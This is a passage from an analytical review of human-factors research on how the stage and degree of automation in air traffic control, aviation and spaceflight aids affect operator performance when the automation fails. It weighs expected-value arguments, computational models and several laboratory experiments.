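Manual work has a value of zero because the gains and losses are relative to it. The low-degree aid is worse than manual work once failures exceed 6/86, or about 7%. With these numbers, the high degree is best if fewer than 3.2% of cases are failures, the low degree is best between 3.2% and 7%, and manual work is best above that.

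Suppose the example also included a medium-degree aid that gains 8 units per routine case, halfway between the other two. It could be the best of the three only if it lost less than 140 units in a failure, the midpoint between the other aids' losses of 80 and 200. If it loses 110, it is the best whenever failures make up between 2.2% and 6.25% of cases. If it loses 170, it is never the best, because it beats the low-degree aid only when failures are rarer than 2.2% and the high-degree aid only when they are more common than 6.25%. A medium degree is therefore a good compromise only if most of the extra loss comes in the step from medium to high. If the extra loss is proportional to the extra gain, one of the extremes is always at least as good.

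The calculation assumes that both aids fail equally often, but the high-degree aid may fail more often because it performs more functions that can go wrong. It could predict a conflict correctly and still recommend a turn into the path of a third aircraft. If the low-degree aid fails in 2% of cases, the high-degree aid is the better choice only if it fails in less than about 2.7%.

A more serious problem is that the probability and the cost of a failure are not independent. Operators who have seen the automation fail last week have reason to keep checking it. Operators who have never seen it fail have much less reason, and may take longer to believe that anything is wrong. According to Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, failures of highly reliable automation have a much greater performance cost. They cite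 a meta-analysis by Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. (A "black swan" is a rare event that nobody expected, and NextGen is the programme to modernise American air traffic control.)

If engineers halve the failure rate in this example from 2% to 1% and the losses stay the same, both aids improve and the high-degree aid extends its lead. But suppose operators become so unused to failures that each one costs 500 units instead of 200 with the high-degree aid, while the loss with the low-degree aid stays at 80. The expected value of the high-degree aid then falls from 5.8 to 4.9 units per case despite its greater reliability, and that of the low-degree aid rises from 4.3 to 5.1, making the low-degree aid the better choice.

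This reversal depends on numbers chosen to produce it. The expected loss per case is *p* × *L*, so halving the failure rate reduces it unless the loss from each failure at least doubles. Whether real losses grow that fast as failures become rarer is hard to test, because an experiment can't reproduce years of faultless operation. In the robotic-arm experiment that Wickens describes, the automation failed on the seventh trial, after several hours of practice and six trials without a fault. A result like this may underestimate the loss from a failure that happens once in a career.

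### Computational models

The expected-value rule requires an estimate of how badly operators will handle a failure, often before anyone has built the system. Angelia Sebok, of the American research company Alion Science and Technology, worked with Wickens and others on software to predict this. In 2017, Sebok and Wickens presented three of their tools in one journal article, covering a flight management system, a robotic arm and a process-control system.

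The Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT) evaluates designs for the flight management system, the computer pilots use to plan and manage an aircraft's path. Sebok, Wickens and colleagues (2012), in *The Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT)*, argued that designers must find problems between people and automation well before a system enters service, because future aviation would rely on automation even more. Sebok, Sarter and colleagues (2011), in *The Automation Design Advisor Tool*, explain that the designer enters the positions of the displays and controls, the steps of each procedure, and details such as how noticeable a change on a display is. Six modules then score the design from 0 to 10 on matters such as layout, confusing terms and complexity. The complexity module, for example, deducts points if the system has many modes, if something other than the pilot can trigger a mode change,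 or if a mode change deletes a limit the pilot had set. The tool also predicts where pilots will look and whether they will notice a change.

Four evaluators used the tool to assess three designs: a current airliner system, a current business-jet system and a concept for the future. The future concept scored better than the current systems, while the comparison of the two current systems gave mixed results. The future concept's advantage, about 30%, was similar to the one Mumaw and colleagues found for a new autopilot interface in a 2006 experiment. However, two evaluations of the future concept differed, and Sebok and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were sensitive to the evaluator's assumptions and the depth of the analysis. Even if the evaluations had agreed perfectly, they would be weak evidence about the lumberjack effect, because the tool mainly measures how well a design communicates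 with the pilot, and two designs with the same degree of automation could receive very different scores.

The robotic-arm tool is closer to the theory. *MIDAS-FAST*, by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, describes software in which the user sets up a mission for an astronaut operating a robotic arm. The arm's path, hazard warnings and cameras can each be automated to different degrees. The software predicts the astronaut's actions, eye movements, workload and situation awareness, and the response if the automation fails.

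Wickens explains how the model gets from the degree of automation to a missed failure. It first calculates how likely the operator is to look at each display:

probability of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes to it from the previous display. Expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is how much the display matters to the operator's task. Each term is a number, and the numbers for expectancy and value change with the degree of automation. The model uses these numbers to calculate how long the operator will take to look at the display that shows the arm leaving its intended path, and a longer delay makes a collision more likely. In this model, complacency is the result of looking at displays in proportion to how often they usually show something useful.

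The researchers compared the predictions with how people behaved in a simulator under three conditions. Some participants steered the arm by hand, others steered by hand with an orange line on the screen marking the best path, and in the third condition an autopilot followed the line. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates sent the arm towards a table. The predicted and observed results had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

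The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on three points, one for each condition. By the standard two-sided test, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time even if the model had no predictive value. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predictions were the right size, and people did worse than the model predicted. Wickens attributes this to people looking at the relevant display without taking in what it showed. If he is right, less frequent checking explains only part of the drop in performance when automation fails, and a model of eye movements won't predict the rest.

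The process-control tool S-PRINT predicts how an astronaut on a long mission would cope with a sudden failure. In its main scenario, the astronaut uses a robotic arm to move a colleague while monitoring the system that maintains the cabin's atmosphere. The user of the tool chooses whether each system runs manually or automatically, how reliable the automation is, and which failure occurs. Other inputs describe the astronaut's sleep and the demands of competing tasks. The tool predicts how long the tasks will take, how accurately the astronaut will do them, and which ones the astronaut will drop if there are too many.

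Sebok and colleagues calculate the penalty for an automation failure as the sum of three equally weighted parts. One part increases with the degree of automation and another with the automation's reliability. The third applies if nothing alerts the astronaut to the failure, for instance if a display keeps showing data from a broken sensor instead of going blank. The total penalty lengthens the time the astronaut needs for the tasks.

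This rule is convenient but makes strong assumptions. Adding the penalties implies that higher reliability worsens performance under failure by the same amount at low and high degrees of automation. The causal chain suggests that the effect is smaller at low degrees, because an operator who still does most of the work by hand has fewer opportunities to become complacent. The rule also combines stage and level into a number for the degree of automation, although the underlying scale only ranks systems and can't rank all of them.

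Ten people at NASA's Johnson Space Center tried an early version of S-PRINT, using a scenario about detecting and putting out fires. Eight gave feedback, and Sebok and colleagues concluded that the tool was useful. For one user, the model's fatigue component gave identical results under very different conditions, a problem the developers traced to two similar menus. The trial tested whether people could use the software, not whether its predictions were correct.

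A separate experiment compared the tool's account of task switching with human behaviour. Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, had 56 participants divide their time between a robotic arm, either manual or highly automated, and a simulated system that controlled the spacecraft's environment. A decision aid helped them diagnose and repair faults in that system, but the aid failed without warning at the end of the experiment. The researchers measured how participants divided their visual attention, so the experiment tested the link between automation and attention.

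S-PRINT predicts that failures harm performance more at a higher degree of automation, but this is not separate evidence for the lumberjack effect. S-PRINT's developers based the penalty for degree on the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, so the tool would make this prediction whatever its users did. An experiment could test whether the penalties are about the right size, but the developers assumed the direction of the effect.

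## Why a change of stage and a change of level may differ

S-PRINT represents the degree of automation as a single number, so a later stage and a higher level count as the same kind of change. Onnasch and colleagues, however, concluded that losses under failure are most likely when automation crosses from information analysis to action selection. If this boundary exists, the harm that added automation does to performance under failure depends on the stage at which the designer adds it.

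Their explanation takes only a few sentences. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Automating a further stage removes a different kind of mental work, whereas raising the level within a stage removes more of the same work.
2. Operators who choose their own actions examine the situation more closely, and remember it better, than operators who receive an action from a machine.
3. This knowledge helps them when the automation fails.
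4. Analysing the data by hand does not protect them to the same extent.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which Onnasch and colleagues leave unstated. If manual analysis protected operators just as well, the losses would begin as soon as automation took over the analysis. They also proposed the explanation after seeing their results, so those results can't be used to test it.

### The work that remains

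What operators do in each role supports the first premise. According to Gouraud and colleagues, a person in direct control plans, decides, selects responses and carries them out, while a person who monitors only has to scan information sources and compare them with what they have learned to expect.

Suppose the conflict aid warns a controller that two aircraft will come too close in four minutes. The controller must still decide which aircraft to move and where, and so has to look at the surrounding traffic. In doing so, the controller may see that one of the two has already begun to climb and that the warning is wrong. If the aid instead recommends a left turn, the controller can accept it with one keystroke, without looking at the traffic. The controller can still check, but the task no longer requires it.

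A change of level can alter the kind of mental work a person does as well as the amount. When an aid draws the projected path of each aircraft, the controller still has to judge whether any of them will reach the same point at the same time. If the aid instead reduces the paths to one warning, the controller no longer makes that judgement, even though only the level of automation within information analysis has changed.

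### The generation effect

Onnasch and colleagues base their claim about memory on the generation effect, which Slamecka and Graf established in *The Generation Effect* (1978) with five experiments on students at the University of Toronto. In the first experiment, one group saw a word, a rule and an initial letter, for example "rapid", "synonym" and "f", and had to produce "fast". The other group read both words. Everyone said both words aloud. The cue and letter left so little choice that both groups ended up with almost the same words, so the first group couldn't gain an advantage by picking words that were easy to remember. In a test immediately afterwards, those who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about their answers.

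The effect also appeared when participants recalled the words without cues, and knowing that a test was coming made no difference to recognition. The second finding helps the argument because operators don't study the traffic to pass a memory test. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that experiments exaggerate the effect when the same people read some items and generate others, partly because the two kinds of item compete for attention. An operator who uses one aid all day is more like someone who reads the entire list, so the smaller estimates from experiments with separate groups are probably the relevant ones.

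Some evidence goes beyond word lists. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports that people also retained arithmetic skill and invented vocabulary better if they had produced the answers themselves. Control tasks resemble word lists even less than these tasks do.

One reason is that generating an answer may improve memory for the wrong item. In their third experiment, Slamecka and Graf tested memory for both the cue and the word that participants had produced from it. Generation improved recognition of the word but not of the cue. A later recall test gave a less clear result. People recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read, against 53% and 51% for the corresponding cues, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically reliable. When a controller decides on a left turn, the turn is the produced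 item and the traffic that made it necessary is the cue. After a failure, the controller needs to know the traffic. Other memory experiments suggest that people who generate a whole list process the individual words more thoroughly but the relations between them less. That would be a disadvantage for a controller, who needs to know where aircraft are relative to one another to keep them apart.

The type of failure matters too. Remembering which instructions the aircraft have already received helps the controller if the aid stops, but not if it misses a conflict between two aircraft that have needed no instructions so far. In that case, the controller has to notice the conflict in the current traffic.

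Wickens summarises the effect in his talk as "if you don't act, you can't remember", but choosing an action is different from performing it. Both groups in Toronto said the words, but only one had to come up with them. The effect therefore predicts a loss from having automation select the action, but none from having it carry out an action that the operator chose.

Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, came close to testing this in a control task. At the time, American controllers kept a paper strip for each flight, which they moved and marked as they gave instructions. Critics of a planned electronic system feared, partly because of the generation effect, that controllers would remember less if they stopped handling the strips. In the study, 20 qualified controllers, all instructors, handled simulated traffic. Ten used normal strips.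 The other ten were not allowed to touch their strips, which were glued in place and showed only four of the usual 31 pieces of data.

When the researchers interrupted the task and asked for the position of every aircraft, the group with glued strips placed 44% of them correctly with the right call sign, compared with 30% for the normal group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what the critics feared. The group with glued strips was also better at remembering to grant pilots' requests that had to wait. This result may not be robust, because controllers in a later experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration took longer to grant requests when they had no strips at all.

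With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss. It also removed record-keeping and left every choice of manoeuvre to the controller, so it provides little evidence about the boundary. Like the word experiments, though, it suggests that merely carrying out the steps of a task is not what makes people remember.

The fourth premise has a larger problem. A controller who works out that two aircraft will collide has generated a prediction, just as one who works out a left turn has generated an action, so the controller should remember the prediction better than a computer's warning. The generation effect alone therefore predicts some loss when automation takes over the analysis and a further loss when it takes over the choice. To explain a boundary between analysis and choice, we have to add that people examine more of the situation when they choose an action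 than when they analyse it. This is plausible for a controller who must find a clear route through traffic, but much less so for an operator who looks up the standard repair for a fault.

### Levels within the decision stage

The operator's choice does not disappear all at once when automation enters the decision stage. How much of it remains depends on the level.

| What the aid does | What the operator must do | How a wrong manoeuvre gets through |
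|---|---|---|
| Lists several manoeuvres | Compare them and pick one | The operator picks a bad one, or all are bad |
| Recommends one and waits | Approve or reject it | The operator approves it without checking |
| Acts unless the operator vetoes | Object in time | The operator is busy, slow or inattentive |
| Acts without asking | Nothing beforehand | Nobody can stop it, only correct it afterwards |

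*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on automation that explains itself, describes experiments that gave operators different tasks. In one, the automation offered two plans for sending an unmanned vehicle to search an area, and participants chose the better plan by comparing travel time, search time and fuel consumption. In another, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected a proposed solution to each conflict. Both aids support the decision stage, but the search task requires people to compare figures, while a controller can accept a solution without checking anything.

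If active choice is what protects operators, they should lose the most protection when automation goes from listing options to recommending one. That change of level happens within the decision stage, past the boundary between stages. The generation effect is harder to apply here, because someone who picks from a list chooses an action but does not produce it.

The rank of a level can also matter less than details that the scale leaves out. One is the time allowed for a veto. Suppose that checking a recommended turn takes 15 seconds, and that the controller first has to finish something else, which takes anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds with every delay equally likely. If the aid waits 20 seconds before acting, the controller completes the check in time in one case out of six. With 30 seconds, this rises to half of the cases, and with 45 seconds to all of them. All three versions are at level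 6 of the ten-level scale. The longest wait gives as much protection as an aid at level 5, which does nothing until the controller approves, provided that controllers check equally often with both. (The times are invented, and a wait of 45 seconds is no use if the aircraft are 40 seconds apart.)

Controllers may not check equally often under the veto and approval systems. In the experiment by Lorenz and others, the operators whose aid acted unless they objected spent longer checking. Manzey and colleagues report that these operators also performed better after a complete breakdown, though the cause is uncertain. Suppose controllers try to check 90% of recommendations when the aid will act unless they veto it, but only 70% when it waits for approval. If they reject every wrong turn that they check in time, the veto system, which is the higher level of automation, stops 90% of wrong turns with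 a 45-second wait, against 70% for the approval system. With a 20-second wait, the veto system stops only 15%.

The visibility of alternatives has a similar effect. An aid can recommend a left turn alone, or it can also show how close each possible manoeuvre would bring the aircraft to others nearby. The level is the same in both cases, but only the second display lets the controller quickly see if a climb would be safer. Conversely, a list of five manoeuvres ranked by the computer works much like a single recommendation if the controller always takes the first entry. An experiment that compares "options" with "one recommendation" therefore needs to control what else is on the screen.

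### Other explanations for a loss at the boundary

A wrong diagnosis can mislead the choice that follows it, whereas the case for the boundary assumes that an operator who still has to choose will notice the error. In the simulated space capsule that Manzey and colleagues used, the operator deals with a fault by picking the matching repair from a menu. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis will therefore pick the wrong repair, without getting any further information that might reveal the mistake. In two earlier studies with a similar task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The aid in those studies also suggested the steps to take, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two stages. However, only a minority of those who had first checked all the necessary readings made the error. Checking seems to have mattered more than having a choice left to make.

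This suggests that the boundary should appear only in some tasks. If the right action follows directly from the diagnosis, automating the choice removes little thinking and should do little harm to performance when the automation fails. If the choice depends on facts outside the diagnosis, such as the position of a third aircraft, automating it should do more harm.

Poor performance after a breakdown may also come from lost skill. In the space capsule, a repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator normally has to control the faulty subsystem by hand. The most automated aid also took over this control, so its users got less manual practice. Manzey and colleagues found problems in returning to manual work only with that aid. The loss therefore appeared between action selection and action implementation, one stage later than the critical boundary. A simple test could separate skill from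 awareness by announcing the breakdown in advance and giving operators a full description of the system's state before they take over. If those who used the most automated aid still do worse, lack of awareness is not the whole explanation.

The most basic objection is that studies comparing stages of automation usually also vary how much is automated. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic with one of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted all aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, so the students had to judge which pairs were in conflict. The higher-degree aid found and resolved the conflicts. Each aid missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer to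 resolve the missed conflicts than students with the lower-degree aid, but resolved about as many.

Griffiths and colleagues describe this as a contrast between the first two stages and the last, which crosses the critical boundary. But the higher-degree aid also did more of the analysis, because it distinguished real conflicts from near misses. The students didn't choose a manoeuvre in either condition. They decided only whether a pair of aircraft needed separating, and when they clicked on both, the simulator made one climb 1,000 feet. The delay may therefore come from losing practice at judging conflicts, which belongs to information analysis. It can't come from losing the choice between a turn and a climb, since the students never had that choice. The group with the lower-degree aid also raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to intervene.

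An experimenter can't hold the amount of automation constant while changing the stage, because amounts at different stages have no common unit. The experimenter could instead match aids by their routine benefit. Suppose an aid that improves the analysis and an aid that recommends actions save controllers the same amount of time in routine work. If the one that recommends actions still leads to worse performance when it fails, stage has an effect that the size of the routine benefit doesn't explain.

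### Three predictions

The arguments lead to three different expectations about failure performance. The table illustrates them with invented figures for four aids, each of which includes the functions of the one before. Each figure is the percentage of conflicts that controllers resolve after the aid fails.

| Prediction | Projected paths | One warning | Warning and several manoeuvres | Warning and one manoeuvre |
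|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the boundary | 80 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Steady decline with degree | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Interaction of stage and level | 80 | 78 | 75 | 50 |

A jump means that performance falls when the aid begins to propose manoeuvres, whatever the level on either side. In a steady decline, every increase in degree lowers performance, and a change of stage has no special importance. The table uses equal steps for convenience. An interaction means that the effect of level depends on the stage. Here, raising the level does little harm while the aid only analyses information, but a great deal once it proposes actions. We should expect an interaction if having a real choice to make protects operators.

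All three predictions give a drop of 25 or 30 points between the first aid and the last, so comparing only those two aids would not show which prediction is right. Adding the aid that gives one warning would help identify a steady decline, but a jump and an interaction would still produce almost the same results. Separating all three requires at least two levels on each side of the boundary and the same kind of failure for all four aids.

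## Laboratory experiments that change the stage

Most experiments on the stage of automation compare two or three aids that automate the same task up to different stages. With so few aids, they cannot distinguish a sudden drop in performance at the critical boundary from a steady decline or an interaction. They can still show at which step performance under failure gets worse, and with which kind of failure.

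### Status information and recommended action

Crocoll and Coury made one of the earliest comparisons in 1990, using an aircraft-identification task and an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw only an aircraft's status, such as "hostile", while others saw only a recommendation on whether to engage it. According to a later summary by Parasuraman and colleagues, the aid's mistakes hurt performance more among participants who received recommendations.

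In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder made a similar comparison with pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small wing at the rear, can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes matters worse. One aid showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions and responses when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The gap in performance between accurate and inaccurate information was wider for the aid that recommended responses, but this doesn't necessarily mean that pilots did worse with that aid when it was wrong. Rovira and colleagues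 found a similar pattern in military command decisions.

The icing result is some evidence against the idea that automating the choice of action does little harm when the right action follows directly from the diagnosis. Icing comes close to that case, because a pilot who knows where the ice is also knows which recovery to use, yet the recommendation seems to have made a difference. Perhaps a pilot given only the diagnosis must still recall the procedure, and in that time may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the aid implies, while a pilot given a recommendation can act without that pause. This is conjecture, since the comparison shows what pilots did with each aid but not why.

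### Aids that diagnose, recommend or act

Manzey and colleagues extended the comparison to an aid that carries out the action. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students who had never done the task before looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. They spent four and a half hours learning the possible faults and repairs, passed a test on them, and came back on another day for the experiment.

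A master alarm signalled each fault. The student then had to work out which of nine faults it was, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and order the matching repair. Readings were hidden until the student clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults, but the hardest also required the student to intervene in the system and see what happened. Because every reading needed a click, the researchers could record which readings each student had checked. The students also had to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

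One group of 14 students worked by hand throughout, and three other groups of 14 each used one of the aids. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three blocks, the aids diagnosed all 18 of these faults correctly, but they misdiagnosed a seventh fault added to the fourth block. In the last block, the aids were removed and everyone worked by hand again. The aided groups therefore faced two kinds of failure, a wrong diagnosis and the obvious loss of the aid.

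| What the aid did | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Manual control after losing the aid, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Also listed the necessary actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Also carried out the actions once the student agreed | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

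The first two aids lie on either side of the critical boundary, but their results were almost the same. Nearly all the changes, both good and bad, came with the third aid.

The students had just learned the repair for every fault, so they learned little new from a list of actions, and it did not save them time in ordering a repair. People have little reason to depend on an aid that brings hardly any routine benefit, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the trade-off begins at the boundary. If choosing an action had been harder, the second aid might have helped more when it was right and done more damage when it was wrong.

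The third aid's advantage in controlling the oxygen was expected, since it was the only one that took over this work during a repair. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, but users of the third ordered repairs faster because they spent less time checking the diagnosis before accepting it. Part of the routine benefit therefore came from reduced checking, which, according to the theory, also causes losses under failure.

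The reduction was selective. On average, students in all three groups looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, with 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. For the hardest faults, users of the third aid completed fewer of the necessary steps than the other two groups. They usually looked at the readings but left out the interventions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to carry out repairs themselves, and suggest that the habit of not intervening had carried over to their checking.

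#### The wrong diagnosis

Less checking did not lead to more errors when the diagnosis was wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, one student of 14 misidentified the same fault. The aids reduced the share of correct answers from 93% to 57%, although the researchers had warned the students that the diagnoses might be wrong and told them to check.

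With the aid that only diagnosed, 42.9% of users followed the wrong diagnosis, the same share as with the two later-stage aids combined. The groups were too small for this to be strong evidence that stage made no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −32 to +32 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a true increase of 25 percentage points in the share of users misled by later-stage aids.

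Skipped checks explain only some of the errors. The click records show that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before. Manzey and colleagues think that many of those who missed it looked at the numbers without taking them in. Wickens gave the same explanation for why some people in the robotic-arm experiment did worse than his model of eye movements predicted. If this explanation is right, records of where operators look will overstate how much they know.

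A second experiment, with 88 students, examined these errors more closely. It used only the most automated aid, so it doesn't compare stages. The students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and half also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, look without taking in what they see, or notice that the readings contradict the aid but trust it anyway. The researchers also found that experiencing a failure affected behaviour more strongly than a run of successes.

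Only the first two reasons fit the theory that operators lose track of the situation. An operator who notices the contradiction but dismisses it has the necessary knowledge. Giving that operator more of the decision might not help, because the problem is how much weight they give the computer's answer.

#### The loss of the aid

In the last block, the three groups that had lost their aids diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster, so two hours of automatic diagnosis had not measurably damaged their ability to diagnose. Students who had used either of the first two aids also kept the oxygen in range better than at the start, as people do with practice, but those who had used the third did slightly worse.

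The evidence for this difference is weak, as Manzey and colleagues themselves say. When they pooled the first two groups and compared them with the third, the result was barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). The pattern is still plausible, because the students got worse only at the skill that the aid had exercised for them. It suggests that a designer who wants to preserve a skill should consider which actions the operator still practises, regardless of the total amount of automation.

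### Giving up the final action

Recommending an action and carrying it out both lie beyond the critical boundary, so if crossing the boundary did all the harm, moving from one to the other should add little. Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft tested this prediction in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, published online in 2021. Participants tracked the vessels around a simulated submarine and classified them by their movements. One aid recommended classifications and another entered them directly. Late in the task, the automation made a wrong classification, and participants were less likely to notice it if their aid entered classifications than if it only recommended them. In the space capsule experiment, by contrast, no more people were misled when using the aid that acted than when using the others. But that aid waited for the student to confirm its diagnosis, so its users had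 to look at each fault at least briefly.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) examined the same step in a military setting. Twelve pilots, with roughly 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience, did three tasks at once in a flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on a path drawn on the display, corrected any of nine lights and gauges that left their normal state, and attacked ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, each shape requiring a different weapon.

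The computer helped only with the targets. With full automation, it found and identified each target, chose the weapon and released it. With partial automation, it did everything up to the release, and the pilot checked the target and the weapon before firing. Every pilot flew for six minutes with each version and did three shorter trials entirely by hand.

The pilots corrected the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of the weapon, in 3.28 seconds on average against 3.81 with full automation. They followed the flight path more accurately when they gave up control of the weapon. Both differences barely reached significance, and neither form of automation changed the pilots' ratings of their workload. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep the final decision to fire. His data do not clearly favour that design, because they require a designer to weigh half a second in monitoring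 against a small gain in steering. (The paper's text and graph show that automation improved steering, but the average errors it prints, 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, say the opposite. The two numbers may have changed places.)

Hancock's experiment provides little evidence about performance under failure. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. The pilots knew they would be asked after the fully automated trial how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and only one of them got the number wrong. Expecting that question gave them a strong reason to watch, which operators in daily work may not have. Noticing the error is also less useful under full automation, where a pilot can only count it, than when the pilot keeps control of the weapon and can refuse to fire.

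Better evidence on failures with more serious effects on the task comes from *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014), an experiment by Huiyang Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok on a simulated robotic arm. The 36 participants played an astronaut moving the arm from place to place. Automation could recommend which camera to use and control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage at which it helped. In some scenarios, either the automatic path control or the automation that kept the arm away from hazards failed.

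As long as the automation was reliable, performance improved and workload fell as the stage rose. When it failed, performance dropped severely at the later stages, sometimes because participants did not notice the failure and sometimes because they found it hard to recover. Li and her co-authors therefore recommended a medium stage. Among these experiments, theirs comes closest to the full pattern of the lumberjack effect. However, losing help with steering an arm does more immediate damage than losing advice about which camera to choose. Some of the extra loss at the later stages could therefore come from the importance of the automated job, even if participants were equally attentive at every stage.

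Their recommendation also holds only if most of the extra loss comes with the final increase in automation. That is plausible here, because an arm that steers itself can hit something before anyone intervenes, but a medium stage has to be justified separately for each system.

### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

Most of these experiments used small groups, which makes a result of "no difference" hard to interpret. Griffiths and colleagues had 102 students in each of their two groups, enough to detect much smaller effects. The students accepted aircraft into a sector of airspace, prevented conflicts between them, and handed them on as they left. After training and half an hour of manual practice, they spent three half-hour sessions with either the highlighting aid or the one that resolved conflicts itself. Each aid missed two conflicts per session.

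The 12.1-second delay with the aid that resolved conflicts is 0.46 standard deviations (d = 0.46), so the standard deviation must have been about 26 seconds. Students within each group therefore differed from one another far more than the group averages did. If the times were normally distributed, a randomly chosen student with the more automated aid would be slower than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 63% of the time.

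The times include only conflicts that students resolved, and the share resolved did not differ reliably between the groups, so the higher degree of automation typically delayed students but still left them enough time to act. In busier airspace, or with less warning, the same delay could cause a loss of separation. The experiment can't show how often, because its time limits were specific to the students' task.

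A comparison of two groups of 14, as in the space-capsule experiment, would detect an effect of this size (0.46) only about one time in five. Many small experiments that reported no difference between stages could therefore have missed a real one.

Griffiths and colleagues had expected the more automated aid to reduce workload, but the difference in the students' ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The students also tended to feel less engaged with the task with it. They trusted the more automated aid considerably more (d = 0.95), although both aids missed the same conflicts. One reason may be that the simpler aid highlighted many pairs that turned out to be safe. These highlights may have felt like mistakes even though the students knew to expect them.

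The experiment did not measure how well students detected conflicts while the aids worked, so it covers only the failure side of the trade-off. It also did not measure situation awareness, so it cannot show whether changes in awareness explain how students performed when the aids failed.

The students' ratings give some indirect evidence about that chain. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A similar rise in fatigue went with odds lower by a factor of 1.4. These relationships did not differ detectably between the two aids.

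Students were worse at spotting conflicts during busier spells, even in the group with the more automated aid. This does not fit the simple explanation that they missed conflicts because automation left them with too little to do, since a busier spell should then have helped. However, the link between workload ratings and performance is a correlation, and busy traffic might both raise workload and make conflicts harder to spot. An aid could also harm attention over a whole session while brief peaks of work harm it in a different way.

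Even more unexpectedly, when a student's trust rose above its usual level, the odds of resolving a missed conflict increased by a factor of 1.36. A theory of complacency predicts the opposite. A 2022 experiment by the same group, with the same conflict-resolving aid and 102 students, had found that responses slowed as trust rose, but Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce that finding. They suggest that higher trust might sometimes mean a student has learned to predict what the aid will do, including where it will fail.

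The aids missed a conflict about every 15 minutes, so the students had reason to expect failures. The 12.1-second difference is an average over six of these failures, so it may underestimate the delay after a first failure.

### How often the stage changes alone

None of these experiments changes only the stage of automation. In most of them, the more automated aid does everything the simpler one does and adds a function at a later stage, so the operator also gets help with more of the task.

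| Experiment | What the more automated aid added or replaced | What else changed | Failure performance with the more automated aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | A recommendation in place of the aircraft's status | Participants no longer saw the status | Worse after wrong advice |
| Sarter and Schroeder | A recommended response | Help with one more stage | A larger drop after wrong advice |
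| Manzey and colleagues, first step | A list of actions | Help with one more stage | No clear difference |
| Manzey and colleagues, second step | Carrying out the actions | Less practice at manual control | Slightly worse control after the aid stopped, but no more errors after a wrong diagnosis |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Entering the classification | No need to respond to each recommendation | Fewer participants noticed the failure |
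| *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* | A later stage of help with the robotic arm | Possibly help with a more critical job | Severe losses |
| Hancock | Releasing the weapon | No chance to stop a wrong choice | Hardly measured |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Finding and resolving conflicts | More of the analysis, and less practice at judging conflicts | Slower, but about as accurate |

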